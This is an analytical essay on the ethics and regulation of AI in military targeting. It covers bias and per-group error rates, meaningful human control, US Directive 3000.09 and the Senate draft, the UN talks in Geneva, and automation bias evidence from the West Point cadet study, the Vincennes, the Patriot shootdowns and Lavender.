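*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues, 2025) uses three invented cases to try to show what ethical principles would look like on an operator's screen. The researchers work for the German defence company HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB.

In one fictional scenario, software on a submarine can't decide whether an approaching vessel is civilian or military. Researchers tested this step with a photograph of a whaling ship and a real classifier trained on the 20 most common classes in a reference database of warships. The classifier gave 28 per cent to "training ship", which they treat as a civilian class, and 20 per cent to "patrol boat". A heat map showed that the harpoon on the bow had raised the military score. In the scenario, an officer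 sees the heat map, recognises the harpoon and orders the submarine to dive to avoid a collision.

In the second case, an airborne sensor detects a group of people approaching a military camp, and the software can't determine whether they are running or playing. A camera then shows that they are children, and the software recommends asking the local police to escort them away. Meanwhile, it raises the threat level of a truck heading for the camp after recognising that the people on it are armed. In a district where herders carry rifles, the same rule would keep raising alarms about them.

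In the last case, set in a town, a chat assistant advises an operator that an enemy armoured vehicle beside a school is not a valid target. A drone later finds wounded soldiers there.

Anneken and colleagues found that existing methods could supply many of the parts, including object detection, warnings of low confidence, heat maps and logs of what the operator saw and confirmed, but that other parts were harder. The wide-area sensor can identify only very broad types of object, so the camp needs a second camera. For the town, engineers would have to model the rules of engagement in detail, and such models are difficult to build and to apply to new situations.

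The paper's treatment of fairness is thin. It folds the American "equitable" principle into reliability, on the grounds that biased training data make software less reliable, and it reports no error rates for different groups. The whaling ship is a single image chosen for the demonstration. It shows that a display can help when software is unsure, but biased software may also be confidently wrong. If the classifier had given "patrol boat" 90 per cent, the officer would have seen no warning about ambiguity and had less reason to look for a harpoon.

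### Broader data and error rates for each group

The obvious remedy when a group is missing from the training set is to collect broader data. More footage of herders could help software distinguish a herder from a fighter, but only if the people labelling the footage know the difference, which is why SIPRI recommends involving cultural advisers and more diverse teams. More footage wouldn't correct a bad proxy or a threshold set too low.

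To make its data represent local people better, an army has to watch them more, which intrudes on their privacy and gives the army more information for targeting them. Developers also may not know where an army will use their system, especially if they build it on a general model from a private company.

Error rates for each group are the most direct way to find unequal treatment, but measuring them requires many people whose status testers have verified. If software makes no mistakes about 30 wheelchair users, the true error rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Testers would need about 300 such users without a mistake to be confident that the rate was below 1 per cent. The same assurance for every combination of four ethnic groups, three age groups, two sexes and three landscapes would require 72 samples of that size, or about 21,600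 verified people.

No armed force appears to have published error rates by ethnicity, age, sex or disability for a targeting system in use. The nearest figure for Lavender is the claim, in a +972 investigation quoted by Longreads (2024), that it made errors in about 10 per cent of cases. This overall rate doesn't show whom the errors affected, and it is unclear how anyone identified them. +972 has also reported on an Israeli intelligence database implying that 83 per cent of the dead in Gaza were civilians. That figure covers the war's dead in general, including bystanders, so it isn't an error rate for Lavender.

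Armies have one good reason to keep a targeting system's error rates for each group secret: an enemy who knew which people the software tended to overlook could imitate them. But an army could publish the limit it set, the groups it tested and whether the error rate for each group was within the limit, without revealing the rates.

### Limits on use, monitoring and audits

*Limits on use* can keep a system away from the situations in which bias does most harm, though they don't detect bias. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted would keep autonomous weapons that use AI out of populated areas and allow them to attack only objects that are military by nature. Under these limits, a weapon could attack a tank in an empty desert but not a pickup truck in a town. The limits would rule out many of the attacks for which armies want AI. They also have to keep working when the front moves, because a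 weapon approved for open country may end up in a suburb.

*Monitoring after fielding* can detect some problems even without ground truth. Engineers can compare incoming images and phone records with the training data and notice that snow has fallen, that many phones have gone silent or that more people are using crutches. Such changes mean that old test results may no longer apply, but they don't show how many mistakes the software is making. To estimate that, an army could have analysts investigate a random sample of flagged people before any attack, without seeing their scores. This would take time and surveillance aircraft, and the analysts might hold the same assumptions about men with rifles that are built into the software, but it would be better than learning only from casualty records. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, found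 no indication that the military had a process for correcting the Lavender model while using it.

An *independent audit* could uncover causes of bias that performance figures don't show, such as rescue workers in the training data or a threshold lowered on a busy night. Auditors would need the data, the labelling instructions and the logs, which companies may refuse to share as trade secrets. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but it is unclear how many states would insist on this. Some technical experts think nobody can adequately audit military systems based on machine learning because they are too opaque. This opacity is a greater obstacle to explaining an individual flag than to checking who was in the training set.

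An audit is only as accurate as its evidence about who was a fighter. In the earlier example, an auditor who relied on the army's casualty records would confirm the incorrect precision figure of 95 per cent. Hospital records, interviews with relatives and the work of outside investigators could help correct the figure, but witnesses may be mistaken or have reasons to lie, and after many strikes nobody can safely reach the site.

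### When not to use the system

An army shouldn't use software to select people for attack if it can't establish who is a civilian in a representative sample of those people. Without that knowledge, it can't measure how often the software is wrong, let alone whether it is wrong more often about one group. Abraham says Israeli intelligence turned to Lavender because it did not know who belonged to Hamas at the start of the war. If so, that lack of knowledge would also have made Lavender's errors very hard to measure.

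Defenders of such tools can fairly reply that human analysts are biased too and that nobody measures their error rates either. An army that replaced its software with hasty human guesses might not protect anyone. But software can repeat the same mistake about thousands of people in a day. An army that can't test either method has reason to demand stronger evidence for each attack, especially since the law presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt.

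An army could also restrict such software to warning that civilians may be near a target. A false alarm would then usually delay an attack rather than kill someone, although a delay can endanger the people the attack is meant to protect. Software that fails to detect wheelchair users would still protect them less than others, so officers could not treat the absence of a warning as proof that a building was empty.

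## What human oversight requires

An army can have a person approve every attack and still leave the decision to software. Officers reportedly had to check only that a person flagged by Lavender was male. They were in the loop and could have rejected any target, but this check gave them almost no grounds for doing so.

The philosopher Wood (2026) points out in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that an operator who presses the button to release a weapon may understand neither the situation nor the machine's limits. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who urged the British government to focus on meaningful control "over individual attacks". But the group said little about what would make control meaningful, and five years later engineers and policymakers still had no detailed theory of it.

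### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed such a theory in 2018. They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which people control what they do when it results from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. A driver has this control when she brakes on seeing a child, but not when a seizure makes her foot hit the pedal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea to people who act through machines, and set two conditions.

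*Tracking* means that the system responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people in the circumstances. Suppose a commander sends a munition to attack an enemy radar, but would call off the attack if the enemy moved the radar onto a hospital roof. A munition that attacks the radar wherever it finds it does not track the commander's reason for calling off the attack. It would track that reason better if it recognised hospitals or referred the decision back to the commander.

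*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for the results. If an army names an officer as responsible for the munition but never teaches that officer how it finds radars, the officer does not meet this condition. If nobody else does either, the army may have created a responsibility gap.

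A system can satisfy one condition and fail the other. A commander who knows that a classifier wrongly flags one in twenty civilian vehicles in towns, and uses it in a town anyway, is easy to hold responsible. But the attacks do not respond to the reasons for sparing the people in the wrongly flagged vehicles. Conversely, software might reliably avoid hospitals although nobody in the unit knows how it recognises them, so nobody could tell when the software was about to stop avoiding them.

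Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition because they cannot follow the reasoning that the law of war requires or adjust to everything morally relevant in their surroundings. Wood thinks the condition demands too much. In Wood's example, a smart thermostat that has learned its owner's habits cools the office because the owner is wearing a thick sweater, but a colleague whose illness makes cold dangerous is about to visit. The thermostat cannot adjust for the colleague, yet Wood holds that the owner still controls it and is at fault for forgetting the colleague. Wood adds that international law does not require weapons to respond to reasons.

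Wood is right that the law places its duties on people, but the tracking condition need not require a weapon that reasons. It can apply to the whole unit. If a munition sends a picture to an operator, it helps the unit respond to a change the munition cannot interpret. Wood's alternative is also easy to meet. On Wood's account, someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun, even though they are using it with criminal negligence. An army could therefore have meaningful control in this sense and still kill many civilians through carelessness. Other rules, such as the duty to take precautions, would have to prevent that.

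### Five conditions a unit could check

In practice, tracking and tracing depend on whether the people who use a unit's weapons have five things. The unit can check for these, but it cannot test directly whether the weapons respond to moral reasons.

| Condition | What the person needs | How a unit could check |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The evidence for an attack, and knowledge of what the sensors cannot show | Hide the software's score and ask the officer why the target is lawful |
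| Time | Long enough to examine the evidence | Compare the hours available with the number of decisions |
| Competence | Knowledge of how and where the system fails | Ask the officer to predict its behaviour in an exercise |
| Authority to refuse | Freedom to reject a target without being punished | Find out what happened to officers who refused |
| Power to stop | A working way to halt an attack | Send the stop command while jamming the radio link, and time it |

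A unit can calculate whether its officers have enough time to examine each proposed target. If an officer needs ten minutes per target, he or she can examine 48 in an eight-hour shift. If the software proposes 100, the officer has less than five minutes for each, and the unit has to add officers, limit the proposals or accept weaker checks. The unit could find out how long officers need by timing them on old cases where investigators later learned the truth.

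Authority to refuse is harder to measure. If no officer has refused a target for a month, the system's proposals may have been good, or the officers may have feared that refusing would hurt their careers. A unit could test this by including some deliberately wrong targets in an exercise, although automation bias might lead officers to approve them even if they felt free to refuse.

These conditions raise different problems for different weapons. An air defence gun on a warship, for example, may face missiles flying just above the sea at 300 metres a second, which will reach the ship about 17 seconds after they appear five kilometres away. An officer cannot properly examine several such missiles in that time, but can decide beforehand when to switch the gun to automatic, which directions it covers, and how low and fast an object must be flying before the gun may fire.

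*What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (Davidovic 2022) describes the US Navy's Aegis system, which can track and engage more than 100 targets at once. Its commander chooses settings called doctrines, which can give the system more autonomy against one type of threat than another. The commander therefore needs enough information and time to choose the setting, and a quick way to switch the system off. The main danger is that the crew leaves it on automatic after the ship has entered crowded waters.

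A commander using a loitering munition may have hours to plan, but doesn't know exactly what it will encounter. The Israeli Harpy circles over an area chosen before launch and attacks radars that are transmitting. Its commander knows the area and the type of target, but not which radar the Harpy will find or who will be standing beside it. Davidovic notes that some people worry about the Harpy's inability to assess harm to bystanders. If a munition has no radio link, the commander cannot stop it after launch.

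A target recommendation system gives people the greatest power to stop an attack, because nothing happens until an officer approves. But the officer may have no information beyond what the software supplies, and may face a queue of other proposals and a superior who wants more targets. A rule that a person must approve every attack would make the air defence gun nearly useless. It would change nothing about the recommendation system, even though officers may have less real control over that system than over the gun.

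### Limits on target, area and duration

People have to exercise much of their control over autonomous weapons before launch. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) recommends limiting the types of target an autonomous weapon may attack, the area and duration of its mission, and the situations and scale of its use.

Wood illustrates such limits with an anti-tank weapon that detects targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A commander can keep it away from farms and building sites, or send it at night when farmers are unlikely to be working. The commander can also require matching readings from several sensors before it attacks, and load a list of markings that identify what it must not strike. Hardware also limits what a weapon can do. A weapon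 with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away, and one that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building.

Limits on area and duration multiply each other. For munitions searching for tanks in farmland, a rough estimate is:

Expected mistakes = heavy civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour × area × hours × share mistaken for tanks

Suppose one civilian vehicle appears in every ten square kilometres each hour, and the munitions mistake 5 per cent of them for tanks. If the munitions search 100 square kilometres for four hours, they will come across about 40 civilian vehicles and mistake two for tanks. If the commander cuts the area to 25 square kilometres and the time to one hour, the expected number of mistakes falls to one-eighth of a vehicle. If this smaller search takes place at night, with a tenth as much traffic, the number falls to about one-eightieth.

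The estimate depends on how well the commander knows the traffic and the error rate. It would be badly wrong if farming families fled the fighting on their tractors at night. A shorter mission helps here too, because less can change before it ends.

The type of target matters for the same reason. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before a weapon strikes it. A tank is much less likely to become civilian between launch and impact. The ICRC would therefore restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, as would most of the experts SIPRI consulted.

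Limits before launch do not guarantee fairness, however. A weapon that mistakes tractors for tanks can put one ethnic group at greater risk because of its members' occupation, as with the herders in district B. This is true even of a weapon without a visible-light camera, which Wood claims cannot discriminate by race.

### Wood's case for weapons off the loop

Wood argues that a commander can have meaningful control over a weapon even if nobody can watch or recall it after launch. Requiring a person to take part in each attack would rule out existing missile defences that often work without anyone in or on the loop. It would also cast doubt on munitions that split into several warheads, because nobody can foresee the exact conditions when they separate. Wood thinks groups such as Human Rights Watch have turned a principle about control into a "ban in disguise". Human Rights Watch has openly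 called for a ban and argued that nothing else can guarantee control over individual attacks.

Armies already accept control that ends when a weapon leaves someone's hands. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building cannot call it back, so has to consider beforehand who may be inside. Wood borrows the researcher Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks people need to be in the policy loop. If a commander wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a grid square, understands the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do, and sets suitable limits, the weapon extends the commander's will.

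Wood contrasts planning an autonomous attack with using a decision support system, which can lead people to let the software decide for them. The planner of an autonomous attack has to think about targets and bystanders before the launch. An officer using a decision support system often starts from the software's recommendation, which then shapes everything the officer considers. An officer who routinely defers to the recommendation has no meaningful control, even while approving every strike. Wood accepts that better design and training can prevent this.

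The comparison with a grenade is weaker for long missions. A grenade explodes within seconds, while an autonomous munition may attack hours after the commander last saw the area. Wood replies that commanders must take more extensive precautions as the distance in time and space increases. That is sensible, but a commander taking precautions at noon cannot know that a soldier will surrender at three o'clock. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of unlawfully killing civilians or soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. Wood's argument is much more persuasive when the targets are tanks and radars than when they are people.

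Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith, because rules are pointless if nobody intends to follow them. But many mistakes come from well-meaning officers who are tired, hurried or poorly trained. A rule about control should work for these officers too, and they are the most likely to set a search area too wide or leave a timer at its default. A commander who accepts a weapon's default settings without thought hands over as much of the decision as one who accepts a recommendation.

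Wood's conclusion does not cover weapons that keep learning in the field, because their commander could not know what they would do. Wood also says that control alone does not make a weapon permissible, and that an unpredictable weapon may violate the rule of distinction even if its commander controls it.

### Davidovic's doubts about the human in the loop

Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, shares the aims of supporters of human control, including safety and fewer civilian deaths, but doubts that a person in the loop reliably achieves them. One reason is that a person can make a system perform worse. In a US programme called CODE, a single person supervises a group of drones. The operator draws a box on the map, confirms the targets the drones find there and accepts their plan of attack. If hundreds of drones share information and change their behaviour in real time, the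 operator may be unable to follow what they are doing. Davidovic argues that if tests showed such a system was more accurate without human confirmation, it would be very hard to justify requiring confirmation on grounds of safety.

The conclusion follows if the tests are good, but an army without reliable ground truth may be unable to show that software is more accurate without a person. Tests also cover only the situations that the testers thought of. One purpose of having a person in the loop is to handle situations the testers missed, and average accuracy in familiar cases is little evidence of how well that works.

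Davidovic's more original argument is that testing can turn oversight into an illusion. Suppose software identifies targets better than people do, but operators distrust it whenever a target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't. The developers remove the confusing image, the operators agree with the software more often, and the system's accuracy rises. If developers keep making such changes, they will end up with a display that makes it easy to agree with the software. Operators will still confirm every target, but they will have less and less reason to reject one.

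This can happen without anyone intending it. In a hypothetical test, the software proposes 100 targets, of which 95 are lawful and five are mistakes.

| | Operator approves everything | Operator checks independently |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets approved | 95 | 89 |
| Lawful targets wrongly rejected | 0 | 6 |
| Mistakes approved | 5 | 2 |
| Mistakes rejected | 0 | 3 |
| Correct decisions | 95 | 92 |

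A developer who cared only about accuracy would prefer the operator who approves everything, because that operator makes more correct decisions, despite approving three more mistaken attacks. Developers could avoid this problem by scoring mistaken approvals and mistaken rejections separately, and by testing each new display on cases where the software is wrong. Clearer displays are compatible with human control if they also make it easier to notice the software's mistakes.

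Davidovic also questions whether a person's distance from the final decision matters morally. Suppose an operator at a military base decides to attack someone in enemy territory who wears an enemy uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching the base. Davidovic sees no significant moral difference between this and programming a defence system to attack anyone who meets the same description, if the data are equally good. On this view, the only reason to have a person confirm each target would be better results.

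This argument depends mostly on the condition that the data are equally good. An operator who watches one person may notice that he has thrown down the launcher and raised his hands. A description written earlier covers this only if somebody thought of it and the sensors can detect it. The argument is stronger when the target is a missile, because a missile cannot surrender. The argument also does not address the objection that letting a machine select people to kill violates their dignity whatever the results.

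Davidovic worries most that armies will treat pretended human control as a safeguard and neglect better ones, including not using a system at all, which she suggests might be right for weapons that find people by facial recognition. Armies can use the five conditions to apply this point. If an officer approving targets lacks the time or information to reject one, the officer's approval adds little protection, and the army should change the officer's working conditions or stop using the system to propose attacks.

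### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. Its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

The directive also has more practical requirements: weapons must be "readily understandable to trained operators", show their status clearly and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. They must also complete an attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If they cannot, they must stop the attack or request further input from an operator.

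New autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The official in charge of research joins them for the development decision, and the official in charge of acquisition joins them for the fielding decision. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

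Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review. One exemption covers weapons that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks under an operator's supervision, which would usually include the air defence gun. Another covers weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, even if software flagged those targets. A new munition that searched for radars by itself would need the review.

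The directive does not require a person to approve each attack or watch a weapon after launch. It sets no maximum search area or minimum decision time, and it does not protect an officer who refuses a target. The senior review examines a type of weapon, usually long before anyone uses it in battle. It may ensure that a munition has a reliable timer, but not that a commander sets it sensibly.

### The Senate committee's text

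On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would put much of the directive into law. The bill's section on autonomy largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into the draft. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft keeps the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

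It also explains that human oversight would require systems to let human operators supervise them, include ways to intervene or end an attack, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. The systems would have to give the people controlling them adequate data, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The department would keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

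These requirements address information and the power to stop an attack more directly than the directive does, and the records would help investigators trace a mistaken attack to the people responsible. But it is unclear how a munition outside radio range could meet the requirement for intervention. If a timer counts as a way to end an attack, the rule changes little, but if an operator must be able to recall the munition, the rule would forbid many weapons that the directive allows. The second reading fits poorly with the rest of the draft, which largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

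The draft would have the Pentagon's independent testing office check that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which would make the tests hard to run. The draft also forbids using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. The draft would bind the department only if both houses of Congress passed it and the president signed it.

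### Two more years of talks in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, the UN conference in Geneva agreed on a two-year mandate to draft a text, without deciding the text's legal force. Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. The conference decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states could block such negotiations (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

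The United States favoured voluntary norms. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), it proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegation had praised the experts' progress on human judgment and control but said they needed more time to work out how existing law applies. It also wanted states to voluntarily exchange information about how they meet their legal obligations.

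Russia argued in September that autonomous weapons could reduce harm and that existing law already covers them, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting. It also said that human control was important for obeying the law, but that each state should decide what form this control takes. If each state does decide, other states will find it difficult to show that its control is inadequate.

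The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, which it wanted states to draft within a year. The Swiss foreign ministry, however, called the agreed mandate a "significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Both assessments are reasonable. The conference moved from discussing a possible text to drafting one, but a state that opposes binding rules can still block them in 2028.

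### What the UN text says about control

The drafters can start from the elements that the expert group adopted by consensus in September, after years of working from successive drafts. A December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which had replaced "meaningful human control" in the talks. Wood suggests that some states probably found the older phrase too political, but sees the new one as continuing the same idea. An earlier 2025 draft required the effects of autonomous weapons to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using them, a requirement that resembles the tracing condition.

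By July 2026 the draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects an army could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also contained four measures for exercising human judgment and control. The ICRC urged states to keep these details. It also asked them to restore an earlier rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, and to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

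The group made further changes in its last week. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the September meeting that the final elements still require control and human judgment and specify how people exercise them. Italy added that people may do so directly or indirectly. But Austria complained that a few delegations had changed the text at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Panama said the result lacked some practical guidance on applying human judgment and control.

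States also disagree about what the remaining words require. On the last day of the September session, Turkey said it did not read the references to control as requiring constant direct human control or creating standards beyond existing law. A United Nations transcript also records Turkey's view that a weapon may act autonomously within limits a person has authorised, which is close to Wood's position.

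The group did make progress on definitions. In July, Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Six weeks later, the group adopted a working description based on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' intent. The chair explained that the description covers a weapon that chooses for itself among a class of targets. A particular formation already identified by the attackers does not count as such a class. Wood's weapon, sent to destroy every armoured vehicle in a grid square, therefore appears to fall within the description, even though Wood considers it fully under human control.

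| Text | What it requires | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", and senior review of many new weapons | Binds the US department, which can change it |
| Senate committee text | The same standard, with supervision, ways to intervene and records | None unless it becomes law |
| UN expert group's elements | Control and human judgment, exercised directly or indirectly | Not binding |
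| ICRC's proposal | No autonomous weapons that target people; limits on target, area and duration for others | Would bind states that joined a treaty |

These differences would matter to the herders in district B. Suppose an army wanted to send munitions over the district for six hours to attack any man carrying a rifle. The ICRC's proposal would forbid it. The American directive would require senior officials to review the munition before the army fielded it, but they might approve it. Under the UN draft of July 2026, whether the attack was allowed would depend on whether the army could anticipate and limit the munitions' effects. A commander who knew that many of the men with rifles were herders could anticipate some of the deaths, but could limit them only by changing the target description or keeping the munitions away from the herds.

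## Whether people catch the machine's errors

An officer with the time, information and authority to reject a target may still approve a mistaken one. People can trust software too much or too little, and either habit can defeat the purpose of having a person check it.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias, or excessive reliance on a machine, leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, someone acts on the machine's wrong advice. For example, software flags a baker's van as a rocket carrier, and an officer approves the strike although the video shows a man unloading bread. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The software might raise no alarm about a building, so the officer never looks at the video and misses the children on the roof.

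Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more accurate than human judgment. An officer who has seen the software make silly mistakes might dismiss its correct warning that a truck is carrying vegetables. Trusting the software too little can kill civilians, as can trusting it too much, so an army can't solve the problem just by telling officers to distrust it.

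*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) explains why officers often find it easier to approve the software's recommendations. It draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who found that people build the best story they can from the information in front of them and treat missing information as if it did not exist. An officer can see the list of proposed targets immediately but may need an hour to find the evidence against one of them. Approval is also safer for the officer, who can blame the software for a bad recommendation but will answer personally for wrongly overriding it.

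More reliable software can make people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 200 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

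### The West Point experiment

Most research on these tendencies is civilian, but in May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy by checking the wing taper, wing tips and tail against a guide. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten more in which parts of the aircraft were obscured. They had seven or ten seconds for each of those ten.

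In most rounds, the cadets gave an answer, received advice from a supposed teammate, and then could keep their answer or switch. The researchers described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

The comparison group was 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. They came from an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn, who ran the same experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, France, China and Russia. In that study, people with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

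The main results come from the easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice for themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
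| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The adjusted estimates are the better measure of automation bias, because people can follow wrong advice only in rounds where the AI gives it. They account for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, do not overlap.

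However, some of the public's switching may have been sensible. With two possible answers, a practice score of 52 per cent is little better than chance, and a person who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests. The adjustment for practice scores only partly addresses this problem.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. The young members of the public responded almost equally to tested and untested advisers. Kahn and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, but the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. When officers trust a system because of its test record, their safety depends on how honestly the tests were reported.

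Kahn and colleagues found no difference in algorithm aversion, and concluded that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice. However, the figure of about 45 per cent probably overstates how often people rejected good advice. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should have produced about 524 rounds with AI advice, close to the 516 in the results. Those 516 rounds therefore seem to include ones in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

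### From cadets to officers at war

The experiment is good evidence that the cadets handled bad advice better than their peers in the survey, but weaker evidence about why. West Point teaches its students about AI, but it also selects them, and the participants were volunteers. Of the 529 cadets invited, 45 per cent completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit. The public answered in 2022, mostly before chatbots became widely known, and the cadets answered three years later. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. That is true, but people's willingness to trust an AI adviser might depend on it.

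The task was also much easier than approving real targets. It took a median of 12 minutes, and no lives depended on the cadets' answers. They had no commander demanding more targets, and they were not reviewing hundreds of cases over a night shift. They also gave an answer before they saw the advice. An officer using a decision support system often sees the recommendation first, which could make it harder to form an independent view. Because the advice was wrong about half the time, the experiment could not show how people behave after weeks with a system that is nearly always right.

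The design also left out errors of omission entirely, because the cadets never had to notice that a warning was missing.

In a larger randomised civilian study cited by the International AI Safety Report 2026, 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work, and when they had a favourable view of AI. Targeting software could easily create the same problem if approving a strike took one click and rejecting it required a written explanation.

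### The Vincennes and the Patriots

Two older cases show people making opposite mistakes under extreme time pressure. In July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

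The shooting down of the airliner is a less clear case of algorithm aversion than it may seem. The US Navy's inquiry found that the Aegis system's data showed the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The inquiry thought that stress might have led them to distort the data without realising it. If so, the crew misread the data rather than distrusting the system, and trusting Aegis more might not have saved the airliner.

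In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. A British inquiry found that Patriot crews had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also thought that the Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited. Ten days later, another Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

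The Patriot crews were professionals whose training contributed to the problem, so it is hard to conclude from the West Point experiment that military training in general protects people from automation bias. Whether it does depends on what they are trained to do when the machine may be wrong.

### What officers did with Lavender

The reports on Lavender, the Israeli tool that scored Gaza's residents by how closely they resembled militants, describe much weaker checks. Amoroso and colleagues summarise investigations by +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, which relied on anonymous intelligence sources. One source said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing. Another, describing the targeting division's work with AI, said that "it really is like a factory" and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced.

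The Israeli military denied this account in 2024. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that its information systems were only tools for analysts, and that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably wrong. They cite later reporting by *The Washington Post* to suggest that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders chose to accept.

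The public evidence establishes less than either side claims. The evidence for the increase in speed is stronger than the evidence for the 20-second checks. According to Tech Brew, a former Israeli chief of staff said one AI system could generate around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 per year previously. But the claims about the length of the checks, the pressure on staff and the reported 10 per cent error rate all come from anonymous accounts that outsiders can't verify. A written directive requiring independent examination doesn't show that officers had time for one.

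The sources may describe officers following policy rather than automation bias. If commanders ordered officers to check only that a target was male, those officers were following that policy, whatever they thought of the software. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that when procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the cause lies with senior decision-makers. Training the reviewers would do little to correct such a policy.

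### The school in Minab

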